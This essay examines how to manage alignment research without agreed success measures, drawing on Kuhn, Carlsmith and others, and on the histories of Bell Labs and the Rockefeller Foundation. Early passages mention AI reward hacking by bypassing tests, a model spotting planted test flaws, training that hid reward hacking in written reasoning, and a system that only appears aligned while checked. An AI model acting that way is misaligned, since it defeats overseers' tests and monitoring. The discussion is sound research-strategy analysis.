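# Managing alignment research when there is no agreed measure of success

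## What a research manager lacks when a field has no agreed measure of success

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals and follow the limits that their developers intend. Some of its aims are fairly easy to test. If a developer wants a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, testers can send it thousands of such requests and count the refusals. Other aims are hard to test, such as getting a model to report flaws in its own work even when nobody else could find them. Testers can plant flaws and count how often the model reports them, but nobody can check how often it reports the flaws that only it could find. A model that recognised the planted flaws as a test could also score as well as an honest one.

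The lack of an agreed measure of success is a problem for research managers, meaning anyone who chooses, funds, supervises or ends other people's research, such as a laboratory head, a funder's officer, a team lead or a mentor. In many fields, managers can use a success criterion, a test agreed before the work starts that determines whether it succeeded. Some fields share a benchmark, a common task with a fixed scoring rule that lets people compare different methods. Managers who have neither use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, the number of reported flaws is a proxy for a model's honesty, but a team could raise that number without making the model more honest. Alignment researchers have few criteria they all accept, though Sam Marks of Anthropic has proposed a measure of progress for one part of the field.

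*Organizational control: two functions* (Ouchi and Maguire, 1975) distinguishes behaviour control, in which a manager watches how people work and corrects them, from output control, in which the manager measures what they produce. After studying employees at five levels of hierarchy, Ouchi and Maguire concluded that neither substitutes for the other. Managers can instruct people only where they know which methods produce the results they want, and they use output measures when they need legitimate evidence of performance. The head of an alignment team often lacks what either kind of control requires, because nobody knows which series of experiments leads to a safe system and no output measure would satisfy a sceptic from a rival group.

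### Kuhn on fields before their first paradigm

The usual terms for describing a field with no agreed measure of success come from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" for a past achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a scientific community takes as the model for further work. He called research that builds on such an achievement "normal science". A field is "preparadigmatic" when its members do not yet share basic concepts, methods and standards for a good result.

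Before Newton, schools of optics disagreed about what light was. One took it to be particles coming off bodies, another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another thought the medium interacted with something the eye gave off. Each school emphasized the observations it could explain best. Every writer felt obliged to "build his field anew from its foundations", and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain light.

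Electrical researchers in the early eighteenth century disagreed about what to study as well as what was true. Those who thought attraction and friction were fundamental treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and put off work on conduction. A rival group thought electricity was a fluid, so they began with conduction, and several of them tried to bottle the fluid. Their attempts led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Yet the fluid theory had trouble explaining many known facts about attraction and repulsion. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to persuade other researchers to accept his theory, but even his theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. A patron in 1740 who backed whichever theory fitted the most known facts could easily have passed over the group whose work would soon lead to the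 Leyden jar.

Once a community accepts a model solution, much of this guesswork goes away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three functions of such a model: it suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to solve them, and is the standard for judging proposed solutions. Without one, a manager has to do these jobs unaided.

A paradigm helps scientists rank problems by giving them a way to pick ones they can assume to be soluble. Kuhn compares this with a jigsaw puzzle, where pieces mixed from two boxes may not make a puzzle at all, because no solution need exist. A paradigm also helps them judge results. A physicist who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths must show from accepted optical theory that its readings are wavelengths, and colleagues who find a gap in that argument may conclude that the physicist has measured nothing. A supervisor can point out the same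 kind of gap to a student. If the project still fails, Kuhn observes, people usually blame the scientist rather than nature, which is harsh but usable feedback. Before Coulomb, experimenters who measured electrical attraction with a pan balance got results that were neither consistent nor simple, and nobody could have told them whether the fault lay in the apparatus, the idea or the question.

Shared standards can lead a community with a paradigm to turn away socially important problems that its members cannot state as puzzles. Kuhn's examples of pressing problems that may have no solution are a cure for cancer and a lasting peace, and a manager of alignment research may suspect that the hardest part of the job belongs on that list. Researchers in a young field do have some standards. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn conceded that the early schools had paradigms of their own, though not yet the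 sort that identifies solvable puzzles. Progress is visible within a school but very hard to see between schools. A laboratory head can therefore build up local standards and use them to give people real feedback, but cannot prove to other schools that the work is going well.

### How far people can check each kind of work

Kuhn sorted whole fields, but a manager has to deal with single projects, which in alignment differ a great deal. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He asks whether AI systems could take over alignment research, but a manager who delegates to a junior colleague has much the same difficulty telling good work from bad. Carlsmith notes that the manager of people does have one advantage, because there is often good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do the research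 well.

In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, researchers judge progress mainly by whether a metric improved. Developers of language models have long used the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. An example in alignment is lowering a model's rate of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating, for instance by bypassing the tests that its code should pass. With such a metric, a manager can set a target and compare two methods. But the metric is still a proxy and can mislead. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025, in a finding Carlsmith cites, that training against bad intentions in a model's written reasoning hid the reward hacking without removing it, so a manager who watched only the written reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

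Carlsmith uses "normal science" for work that people check by experiment or by proof. Evaluating it involves fuzzy questions, such as whether the experiment was well run, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts next. Betley and colleagues did research of this sort in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. They had no score to beat, but other teams can repeat the training, change the code and test rival explanations. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging such work because scientists have a good record at it, and because alignment researchers can inspect the inside of the models they study and rerun experiments at computer speed, which neuroscientists cannot do with brains.

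This is a looser sense of "normal science" than Kuhn's, and a manager who relies on it can miss that an experiment can settle whether a finding is real without settling whether it was worth having. The electrical researchers before Franklin ran experiments, and most of them read one another's work, but they still disagreed about which effects needed explaining. Similarly, two alignment teams could accept every measurement in the insecure-code study and disagree completely about how much it bears on more capable systems.

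Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that nobody can check by experiment or proof at the time of judging it. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and futurism are the standard examples. In alignment, Carlsmith includes the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues for AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue a question in front of a human judge, who may then reach a sound verdict on matters too hard to judge alone. As models have improved, researchers have become able to test ideas of this type, so a project can move out of the category. Work belongs in the category because it can't be checked, however much imagination it took. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it against predictions and mathematics.

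People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions, and alignment researchers do not even agree on whether to attempt them. According to Carlsmith, some think conceptual work is basically the only alignment research that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant. But he also observes that philosophers often agree on what counts as high-quality work while disagreeing about the answers. A mentor may therefore be able to tell a junior researcher that an argument is confused, old, or good without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

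### The dispute over "preparadigmatic"

Alignment researchers often use Kuhn's term "pre-paradigmatic" for their whole field. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth (2021) argues that researchers lack both the answers and the right frames, meaning ways of posing the problem and choosing tools for it. He wants newcomers to bring frames from other fields (his own sources include systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics) and to put a lot of effort into explaining them to people who think differently. Others who agree add that the field should pursue several paradigms at once, because choosing one early could commit it to the wrong definition of the problem.

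The post also describes how one funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, dealt with this problem. According to Wentworth's summary of a fund manager's model, successful applicants for alignment research usually had one of three things: an application that showed they understood the problem and had a real strategy, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. A newcomer could meet any of these conditions before producing any results. These are reasonable proxies for research ability, but a funder that relies on them will tend to find people whose thinking already makes sense to its own circle.

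Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks his colleagues overrate the Kuhnian picture, partly because Kuhn argued from historical cases. Kwa would want to see a study that defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely and tested the account on data since the 1960s. Social scientists have done a small part of this. Pfeffer (1993) describes a survey by Lodahl and Gordon, published in 1972, of 20 university departments in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. Faculty and department chairs ranked seven fields by how far their members agreed on laws, theory and methodology. The rankings matched well, and the social scientists reported less agreement than the physical scientists about what to teach and what to require for a degree. So people can measure consensus, at least roughly, but the survey did not test how a field reaches it, which is the part of Kuhn's account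 that a manager would most like to rely on.

Kwa's larger objection is that alignment is closer to engineering than to science. Scientists without a shared paradigm may disagree about what it even means to explain something, whereas alignment researchers largely agree on what they want to build and are confused about how to build it. Kwa would therefore have them pay more attention to projects like the Apollo program. Kuhn offers some support for this view, contrasting scientists, who are free to choose problems they expect to solve, with engineers, who must take on urgent problems whatever tools they have. But agreement on what to build is much weaker than agreement on how to test whether it has been built. Everyone could see whether the Apollo astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home, but an AI system that shares its developers' intentions may behave just like one that only appears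 to, for as long as anyone is checking.

The disagreement that matters most in practice is about how a field gets its first paradigm. Kwa thinks Wentworth's advice to keep explaining one's frame is misguided, because a paradigm wins acceptance through impressive results, not talk. Kuhn did write that paradigms gain their status by doing better than their rivals on a few problems that practitioners already consider acute. Kwa's rule for choosing problems is therefore to learn what researchers in other camps consider important, then solve some of it with one's own methods. Franklin's work on the Leyden jar fits this rule. But Kuhn also held that somebody must develop a new approach before it has much to show, and that its first supporters choose it on faith, sometimes for reasons of taste they cannot put into words. He added that people who desert a tradition for such reasons alone often turn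 out to have been misled. Kwa's rule is probably the better guide to what a manager should reward, but it helps less in the years before a new approach has results to reward.

People disagree over whether interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, is pre-paradigmatic. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an essay on a research forum, compares the work to the near-random fact-gathering that Kuhn saw in young sciences. It cites a thought experiment in which someone applies the usual techniques, such as disabling a part to see what changes, to a microprocessor and fails to discover how it is organised, even though engineers understand microprocessors at every level. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues instead that interpretability researchers inherited concepts, methods and standards from neuroscience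 and have recently entered what Kuhn called a crisis, when unsolved anomalies pile up and people question basic assumptions. Sharkey accepts that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably conclude the opposite. The disagreement changes little for a team lead, because even Sharkey says that interpretability researchers still lack a satisfactory definition of a "feature", although many of them search for features.

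### Four questions for any manager

Managers in other places and periods have also worked without agreed measures. Four questions help show how they did it, and these apply equally to a telephone company's laboratory in the 1940s and a team inside an AI company now. The answers from famous laboratories should be discounted somewhat, because few people write histories of the places that used the same methods and failed.

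When a field has no paradigm that supplies a list of solvable problems, someone has to judge which problems to work on. It matters whether that person is the researcher, the manager or a customer who needs the answer.

They may have judged progress by a number, a repeatable experiment or only the opinion of colleagues, and each of these can fail in a different way.

A research manager needs to know what feedback researchers got, who gave it, and how soon. A verdict after five years may be accurate but come too late to teach a junior researcher anything.

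Without an agreed measure of success, it is hard to decide when to stop a project. In normal science, a stalled project usually points to a fault in the work, because everyone is confident that a solution exists. A manager without that confidence who sees no result after two years cannot easily tell whether the problem is impossible, the approach is wrong, or the answer is six months away. Someone still needs the authority to end the project and some grounds for using it.

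## Bell Labs: free choice of problems within a company that needed the answers

Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) did research and development for the Bell System, the regulated monopoly that ran most US telephone service until 1984. It opened in 1925 and had more than 14,000 employees by 1965. Its staff invented the transistor and information theory. According to memoirs and oral histories, a small group of basic researchers chose their own problems, but they worked among thousands of people who needed answers and could come and ask for them. This account is less romantic than that of admirers, who often describe Bell Labs as a place where clever people followed their curiosity at a company's expense.

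Mervin Kelly, who became director of research in 1936 and was president from 1951 to 1959, divided the technical work into three areas. Pierce, an engineer who worked under Kelly, quotes his description of them in the memoir *Mervin Joe Kelly* (1975). Research and "fundamental development", the early work of turning a discovery into usable technology, made up the "non-scheduled" area. In the second area, systems engineers decided which new systems the company should develop, and in the third, development engineers designed those systems to a careful programme. Pierce explains that Kelly left research unscheduled because nobody could predict when a really new idea would yield a useful device, or evaluate the device before trying it in practice.

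Few people at Bell Labs did unscheduled research. Gilliam (2023), in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?*, reports that basic researchers made up between 7% and 18% of staff, depending on the year and on which manager made the estimate. Noll (2015), in *Memories*, an account by an engineer who worked there in the 1960s, gives about 6% for the formal research area. Research took a larger share of the budget, about 12%, because some development departments also did research.

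### How researchers found useful problems

Jim Fisk, president of Bell Labs in the 1960s, guessed that out of a thousand scientific problems, a hundred or so would be interesting, and only one or two of those would be truly rewarding to both science and the company. He wanted an atmosphere that would make choosing the right ones "a matter of individual responsibility and essentially automatic", rather than a decision for managers.

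Managers first set a broad limit on subject matter. Morry Tanenbaum, a chemist with a long career at Bell Labs, called the result "circumscribed freedom". Researchers could look around for a while before choosing a problem, but their work was supposed to have some obvious relevance to the telephone business.

Such a limit rules out many bad choices but doesn't help researchers find a good one. John Pierce, later Kelly's memoirist, found this out when he arrived in 1936 with engineering degrees from Caltech. His managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes, which then amplified telephone signals. They suggested that he visit Philo Farnsworth, who was working on television tubes, and otherwise left him alone. In an oral history that Gilliam quotes, Pierce called this "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He guessed that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more guidance.

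Pierce got out of his difficulty by talking to people. He discovered that some colleagues were working on electron multipliers, which amplify a very weak current, and he improved them. Then he learned that others needed better tubes for a new kind of amplifier, so he worked on those, and as the war approached he moved to tubes for radar. As he remembered it, nobody formally told him to do any of this. Gilliam thinks the episode shows the system working exactly as it should. That seems generous, given that Pierce thought it a bad way to treat a beginner, and new hires who never found a problem are less likely to leave oral histories. But his account does show that he found his way because he had colleagues nearby who knew what they needed.

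The only firm rule Gilliam found at Bell Labs was that researchers could not refuse a request for help, whether from the applied staff or from another researcher. A development engineer who was stuck could take the problem to whichever physicist or chemist knew most about it. The expert lost some time but learned what the company could not yet do, and some of these consultations led to new basic research. The requests also gave researchers a rough idea of what the company needed, since a question that kept coming from different departments was probably important.

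Researchers also met the people who would make and use what they devised. Pierce recalled often seeing engineers from Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer, during the war, and said that what he learned from them influenced his research. In 1943 Kelly outlined a plan for branch laboratories at Western Electric's factories, where engineers would finish developing new equipment alongside the people who would manufacture it. Noll describes a programme in which technical staff spent a few months at a local telephone company, saw how the work was done, and came back to look for ways to improve it.

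In 1948 Kelly set up a systems engineering department, which employed about 10% of the scientific and technical staff. He took its members from research, development and telephone operations, and looked for people with analytical talent and enough objectivity to appraise other people's work. They kept up with the research, studied the telephone plant and talked to the engineers who ran it. According to Gilliam, they knew which parts wore out, what repairs cost, and where a technical problem was holding up service, so they could take a costly problem from the field to a researcher who might solve it.

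That last step is Gilliam's reading of their job. In the passages Pierce quotes, Kelly instead emphasizes choosing development projects and guiding the use of what researchers had already learned. Gilliam's best-known example is a plastic covering for telephone cable, which one executive said saved more than the whole research budget for the decade in which chemists developed it. But Gilliam does not say that a systems engineer spotted the opportunity.

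Kelly's account of the Nike antiaircraft missile is firmer evidence. A planning study found that existing knowledge was enough to build the missile, except in one area of radar. Researchers began studying that area at once, and the project started only after they had filled the gap. Kelly said he knew of other large military projects that mixed research with development, probably to save time, and lost time instead.

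With the mobile telephone, Bell's systems engineers turned a vague hope into questions that somebody could answer. In 1947 two Bell engineers, Doug Ring and Rae Young, proposed covering the country with hexagonal cells, each with its own small antennas, so that a limited set of radio frequencies could serve many callers. Little came of the idea until 1966, when rumours that the government might release more radio spectrum led two systems engineers, Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter, to take it up. They asked how large a cell should be, how to split a cell as customers increased, and how to pass a moving caller from one antenna to the next without interrupting the call. They covered their office walls with maps and travelled around the country to count hills. Development engineers later drove thousands of miles with recording equipment to measure how signals behaved.

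Pierce admired Kelly's system but thought it depended on inspired leadership. Under weaker leaders, he wrote, research easily drifts from the organization's purpose, and systems engineers lose track of current research. A manager of alignment research could copy the rule about requests and the regular contact with little effort, but both depend on having people nearby who run AI systems every day and know what goes wrong with them.

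### Kelly's solid-state group, 1945 to 1947

Kelly wanted to replace the vacuum tube after spending years trying to improve it. His group had raised the life of the tubes in telephone amplifiers from 1,000 hours to 80,000, but tubes still used a lot of power and burned out. Before the war he had urged his physicists to look for new devices that the telephone business could use. One of them, William Shockley, later said that this encouragement and new theories about how copper oxide conducts current led him to design an amplifier made from solid material.

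In the summer of 1945 Kelly, by then executive vice president, authorized a single programme of research on solids. The stated reason was that quantum physics had greatly improved the understanding of solid matter, and that controlling the arrangement of atoms and electrons in a solid might give it new and useful properties. The stated aim was new knowledge that engineers could use to make better components for communication systems. This tied the work to the telephone business but let the group decide which materials to study, which effects to look for, and what sort of device to pursue. Because the aim was knowledge, a team that explained why a device failed would still be doing what Kelly had approved.

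Shockley and the chemist Stanley Morgan led the group. It included John Bardeen, a theorist, and Walter Brattain, an experimenter, as well as people who knew chemistry and electronic circuits. Bell Labs deliberately mixed physicists, metallurgists and electrical engineers on the transistor project, according to an essay on Kelly quoted in Physics Today's *New York Times profiles Bell Labs ivory tower with a factory downstairs*. A theorist with a new explanation could therefore ask someone down the hall to test it.

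The programme soon needed this mixture, because its most promising idea had failed. In the spring of 1945 Shockley had calculated that an external electric field should change the current in a thin layer of semiconductor, a material that conducts better than glass and worse than copper. A small signal could then control a larger one, and the layer would work as an amplifier. But colleagues who tried it detected no effect, although the theory predicted an easily measurable one.

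Bardeen proposed an explanation in March 1946: electrons trapped at the surface of the semiconductor were shielding the inside from the field. The group largely stopped trying to build an amplifier and studied surfaces for well over a year. In November 1947 Brattain found that a liquid on the surface let the field get past the trapped electrons. He and Bardeen then tried one arrangement after another, and on 16 December they pressed two gold contacts onto a piece of germanium and got an amplified signal. They showed the device to their managers a week later. It turned out to work by a different effect from the one Shockley had set out to use.

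A manager who had asked for a working amplifier by the end of 1946 would have recorded a failure, and might have ended the project while it was making its most useful progress. Kelly's terms let the group change its question. He wrote that once the transistor existed, Bell Labs "immediately" formed a fundamental development group to learn what engineers would need to know to design transistors for particular uses, so that the scientists could continue their research.

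The case is weaker support for patience than it looks, because the physicists knew a lot about how to judge each step. They could calculate how large an effect to expect, so when it did not appear they could tell that something specific was missing. Brattain could test the predictions of Bardeen's explanation, and the group could measure whether a device amplified. They had what Kuhn calls a paradigm, the quantum theory of solids. Kelly did not know which solid-state problem would lead to something useful, but he knew that people would recognise a solution, whereas managers of alignment research are often unsure of both.

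### How managers judged researchers

Bell Labs had no schedule to check researchers against, so it judged them by what they had done over the year. Noll describes the merit review of the 1960s from both sides. Each year he gave his department head a list of his accomplishments, which could include technical memorandums, published papers, talks and patents. Later he learned that he had received a raise, but at the time he didn't know what had happened in between.

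The department heads in a division met and argued at length as they tried to rank all their technical staff by merit, with comments justifying each position. They sent this rough list to their director, who usually knew something of everyone's work and settled the final order. The director's list was then divided into eight bands, and managers compared it with a separate list of salaries. Someone who ranked high on merit but lower on pay got a large raise, which closed part of the gap.

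Noll saw many weaknesses in this method. Department heads favoured their own people, and quarrels between heads could hurt the staff on either side. Some researchers had harder assignments than others, which made their results difficult to compare. But department heads who had to defend a ranking in front of their peers could not rely on private opinion alone, and a director who knew the work could correct for some of the bias. The method needed several technically competent people who knew roughly what each person had done, but no common measure across fields. The rankings were relative, so managers could agree that one physicist had had a better year than another without agreeing on how good either year was.

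The review gave researchers poor feedback, however. They learned from a raise that they had done well, but not which part of their work had been good. Some directors explained the process to all their staff but kept information about individuals confidential. By the late 1990s researchers were presenting their work and meeting their department heads as part of the review, according to *Looking back on the Schön affair* (Natelson, 2018), an account by a physicist who was then a junior researcher there. Researchers had a running joke about being told, after excellent results in a great year for the company, that they had picked a bad year to do well.

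Researchers got most of their useful criticism from people who understood the work and saw it often. After Pierce became a manager, he spent much of his time dropping in on colleagues unannounced to ask how things were going. Kelly's temper frightened many people, but Pierce reports that Kelly gave even the touchiest of the able researchers a fair hearing, and a year later could remember everything they had shown him. Department heads in the 1990s still ran their own research. Before Natelson could submit a paper to a journal, it went to someone in the division who had no direct connection with the work.

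Researchers also got feedback directly from their experiments. Bell Labs expected scientists and engineers in research to do their own laboratory work and to record and interpret their own data. Noll writes that this was to make sure the person responsible would notice anything unexpected, which a technician might have ignored.

Memoirs describe how managers encouraged research more than how they stopped it. Kelly told a naval research conference that managers must ask what to discard at once and what to eliminate "after limited exploration", but he gave no general test for either. In Natelson's time researchers wrote no formal proposals. They had to persuade a department head to pay for a technician, a junior colleague or a large piece of equipment, and the department head then had to argue for the money with more senior managers. Managers rarely dismissed people for poor performance, but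 they could withhold space, equipment and staff from work that had neither scientific results nor value to the company, so a weak line of research would usually shrink before anyone formally ended it. Pierce was readier than most to say that a whole line of work should stop, and in 1969 he publicly attacked research on speech recognition.

Managers sometimes gave an exceptional person almost complete freedom instead. Claude Shannon had worked on wartime cryptography and the control of gunfire before he published information theory, and he often advised the applied staff. After publication, his managers let him do as he liked, which included building chess machines and riding a unicycle down the hallways. He felt that this freedom was "something of a special favor", and he left for MIT in 1956. Gilliam judges that he accomplished far less with it than under the ordinary arrangement. One career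 is not enough to show that the freedom was the cause, since few people could have followed information theory with anything comparable.

### The Schön fraud

The most serious failure of judgment came long after Kelly's time, when Bell Labs belonged to Lucent, an equipment maker that AT&T had spun off in 1996. Jan Hendrik Schön arrived as a junior researcher in 1998 and worked with Bertram Batlogg, a respected physicist and department head, and Christian Kloc, who grew very pure crystals of organic materials. Schön reported making such materials behave as superconductors and lasers, and building transistors from single molecules. He published 45 papers in 2001, according to *Plastic Fantastic* (Sarachik, 2009), a review of Eugenie Reich's book about the case. A merit review that counted papers, talks and patents would almost certainly have ranked him near the top.

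Managers and co-authors accepted Schön's finished graphs and his explanations of them as evidence that he had done the experiments. Batlogg asked for more data and more experimental details, and later admitted that this had not been enough. Kloc had watched Schön make measurements and work long hours. This was good evidence of hard work, but it did not confirm the numbers in the papers. The machine that laid down the crucial insulating layers was in Schön's old laboratory in Konstanz, Germany. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reported that other physicists later found it hard to understand why Batlogg never went there to see it used.

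Many people doubted Schön's results, but most suspected a mistake in the physics rather than fraud. A former Bell Labs research manager recalls in the blog post *Fraud* (2009) that colleagues would suggest Schön was probably measuring something other than what he thought. Brinkman, the vice president for physical science research at the time, wrote afterwards that most specialists thought the results might be wrong but did not consider fraud. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results. Goodstein (2002) explains in *In the Matter of J. Hendrik Schon* that this did not prove them false, because results in this field depend heavily on the skill and luck of whoever prepares the sample.

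Managers did hear more direct warnings. In the autumn of 2001 they learned of problems with Schön's work and attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. At some point a colleague also accused him of manipulating data, and an internal inquiry cleared him. According to *Fraud*, whose writer was involved in that inquiry, Schön had told a more convincing lie to cover the first. The inquiry had therefore relied on Schön's own explanations, even though he had reason to mislead it.

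In the spring of 2002, physicists inside and outside Bell Labs noticed that graphs in different papers, supposedly showing different devices, matched even in their random noise. Bell Labs then appointed a committee of five, most of them from outside, which published its findings that September. In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. They called six others troubling but not proven, and judged that two had no clear relation to publications.

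The committee could not check the original measurements. Schön had kept no proper laboratory records and had deleted nearly all his raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. He also had no working devices left. But some drafts of his papers still contained the numbers behind the graphs. In one paper on a superconducting plastic, two curves should have come from separate measurements, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. In another paper, Schön had replaced data with a mathematical function, and he told the committee he felt a smoother curve would look better.

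For a research manager, the central finding is that no co-author or other colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. A practice Bell Labs had in the 1960s might have helped. Noll writes that the company issued bound, numbered notebooks, and a colleague had to read, witness and sign any entry that might lead to a patent. Schön's group applied for six US patents on the disputed work. John Rowell, a former director, told Physics Today that internal review had once been far stricter than at universities and that some of the old processes seemed "forgotten or abandoned". The head of physical science research conceded that the use of paper notebooks had declined.

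Scientists at the laboratory did their own measurements so that they would notice surprises. This was a good habit, but it also let a dishonest scientist work with nobody else in the room. Reviewing drafts could not make up for this, because a colleague who reads a draft sees only the data the author has chosen to show. Before the laboratory announced an extraordinary result, someone other than Schön should have seen a device work and looked at the raw data, which would have taken fairly little effort.

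It is harder to decide how far to extend such checks. Beasley and colleagues cleared every co-author of misconduct and found that they had mostly met their responsibilities. The committee left open whether one co-author had done so, because scientists had no agreed standard for what a co-author must verify. Brinkman wanted a rule that some senior author always takes responsibility for a paper. Goodstein feared that collaborations would break down if scientists had to monitor one another's work. A rule that applied only to the most surprising results would address much of Goodstein's concern, because few collaborations produce even one such result a year.

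After the Schön case, Bell Labs required researchers to archive their computer records and to post every manuscript on an internal server for comment. The server let more people see the graphs, and people had caught Schön by comparing graphs. The archive would let an inquiry examine the measurements behind them. *Fraud*, written by a former manager, expresses doubt that any single reform would have been enough and spreads the blame across collaborators, managers, journals, layoffs and the trust on which science depends.

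### Whether monopoly income explains the record

One objection to learning from Kelly is that his employer had no competitors. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) says that engineers who faced no competition could spend decades on difficult ideas. Thirty years passed between the first sketch of a cellular network and its trial in Chicago. Former staff largely agree. Noll says the monopoly gave Bell Labs the freedom to pursue long-term research, and he calls the research a bargain at about 0.3% of the Bell System's revenue in the mid-1960s. Pierce thought that Kelly, who had known only the steady income of a telephone service, may have overestimated how much research other industries could support.

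The break-up of the Bell System in 1984 is the closest thing to a test of whether the monopoly gave research anything besides money. In a study for the National Science Foundation a few years later, Noll compared research and development budgets and staff before and after the break-up. He concluded that both had held up well, though he saw reasons to worry about the future. But according to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead Long Live Bell Labs*, the laboratory cut back areas of physics that seemed unlikely to affect the business and expanded software and networking, going from 80% physical sciences and 20% software and networking to roughly half and half. This change, at a time when funding had held up, suggests that the monopoly had supplied more than money. Competition seems to have shortened the time managers were willing to wait for a result. It may also have made them more willing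 to believe one. According to CERN Courier's *Plastic Fantastic* (2010), Reich's book on Schön's fraud argues that the laboratory's finances played a part in the affair.

Protection from competitors does not explain why Bell Labs did so much better than other well-funded laboratories. The essay *Rebel Labs* points out that most researchers with steady money never win a Nobel Prize, and that rich universities and technology companies have not matched Bell's results. This is a fair argument that money was not sufficient, but it leaves open whether Kelly's methods would have worked without it.

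The monopoly also gave researchers a very large customer. The same company designed and manufactured the equipment and ran the network, so almost any advance in communications had a use somewhere in the company. Systems engineers could trace a fault in the field back to a question in physics because everyone involved worked for the Bell System. Most laboratories would struggle to copy that, however good their managers. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* warns that people can cite Bell Labs in support of virtually any view of research, and we cannot tell from one laboratory how much of its success came from management and how much from its position.

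But the income did not go to the researchers automatically. Kelly twice handed his resignation to the president of AT&T because he thought important work lacked money, and both times he got the funds.

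## The Rockefeller Foundation: funding molecular biology before the field existed

From 1932, Warren Weaver directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity that gave money to scientists at universities in America and Europe. He had no laboratory of his own, whereas managers at Bell Labs could walk down a corridor and ask a physicist how an experiment was going. He concentrated the division's grants on a kind of biology that had no name until he called it "molecular biology" in 1938.

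Weaver had chaired the mathematics department at the University of Wisconsin. Kohler's *The Management of Science* (*Minerva*, 1976) describes him as a conservative classical physicist who had thought quantum mechanics would not last. He arrived in New York convinced that the long-range future of physical science lay in biology, in which he had no training.

His job was new too. In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities had avoided choosing research projects, because their trustees feared the public would accuse them of dictating to scientists. They paid for buildings and endowments at strong universities and let committees of the National Research Council pick the research fellows. One of the charities, the International Education Board, gave $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and only 1.6% of it went directly to research. But universities were growing faster than the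 Rockefeller endowment, and general gifts no longer had much influence on them. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the charities' work into a single foundation that would concentrate on research, so its officers would have to decide which research to support.

### A rule about methods

Weaver's first plan, in the autumn of 1932, covered most of natural science and some psychology. Max Mason, the Foundation's president, cut it to "vital processes" and earth science, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934. Kohler thinks the lack of money helped, because it removed interests that would probably have distracted Weaver. Weaver wrote in the Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* that the programme had developed partly "in response to opportunity, rather than by previous design".

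After the cuts, Weaver had a fairly simple rule for choosing problems, which was to support people who applied new techniques from physics and chemistry to biological questions. One technique was the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution fast enough to separate large molecules such as proteins. Another was X-ray crystallography, which uses the way a material scatters X-rays to work out how its atoms are arranged. A third was the use of isotopes, unusual forms of an element that let a chemist follow a substance through the body.

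Biologists had heard the idea many times and knew how hard it was to carry out, but it gave an outsider something he could judge. Weaver could not have said which theory of the gene was right, but he could find out whether a proposal brought a new instrument to an old problem and whether the applicant knew how to use it. Kohler adds that such projects were almost certain to produce new and often striking results. These results were not necessarily important, but they gave Weaver something to show his trustees.

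Weaver later explained that he had not simply funded more physics because, by the early 1930s, there was every reason to expect the physical sciences to advance without extra money. Dean Rusk, the Foundation's president in 1958, added that the life sciences had seemed ready for a surge and had received less support than they deserved. Both men were writing after the programme had succeeded. Kohler's account of the 1930s adds that many people blamed physical science for the Depression, and that biology was much easier to defend to anxious trustees.

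### Project grants and the people who chose them

Weaver had planned to award fellowships, small grants to individuals, and larger grants that universities would divide up themselves. The financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 forced him to suspend the university grants and most of the small ones. He relied instead on "project grants", which gave a person or group about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, to carry out a planned piece of research. Usually a physical scientist and a biologist worked on the project together.

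Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University received a grant in 1934 to study the biological effects of heavy water. Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh received another to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. The Foundation also helped pay for Max Perutz's research in Cambridge on the structure of haemoglobin. By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects, 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology (the study of hormones) and nutrition, and six in genetics. At the usual rate, they would together have cost roughly $260,000 a year, very little compared with the gifts of the 1920s.

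The grants also gave Weaver more control. He could choose each project separately and often discreetly influence its design before approving it. Because each grant lasted three years, he could let a weak project lapse without having to cancel it, and he could keep renewing a good one.

At first Weaver relied on outside experts, especially the National Research Council's committees and fellowship boards. As he learned more biology and got to know more biologists, he began to look for applicants and select projects himself. The council's committees on sex research and on the effects of radiation kept control of their own areas, but these became a shrinking part of the programme. When Weaver considered setting up six more committees, he wanted them only to survey their fields and suggest promising people. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012) describes how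 two officers in Paris, Wilbur Tisdale and Harry Miller, helped him extend the network across Europe.

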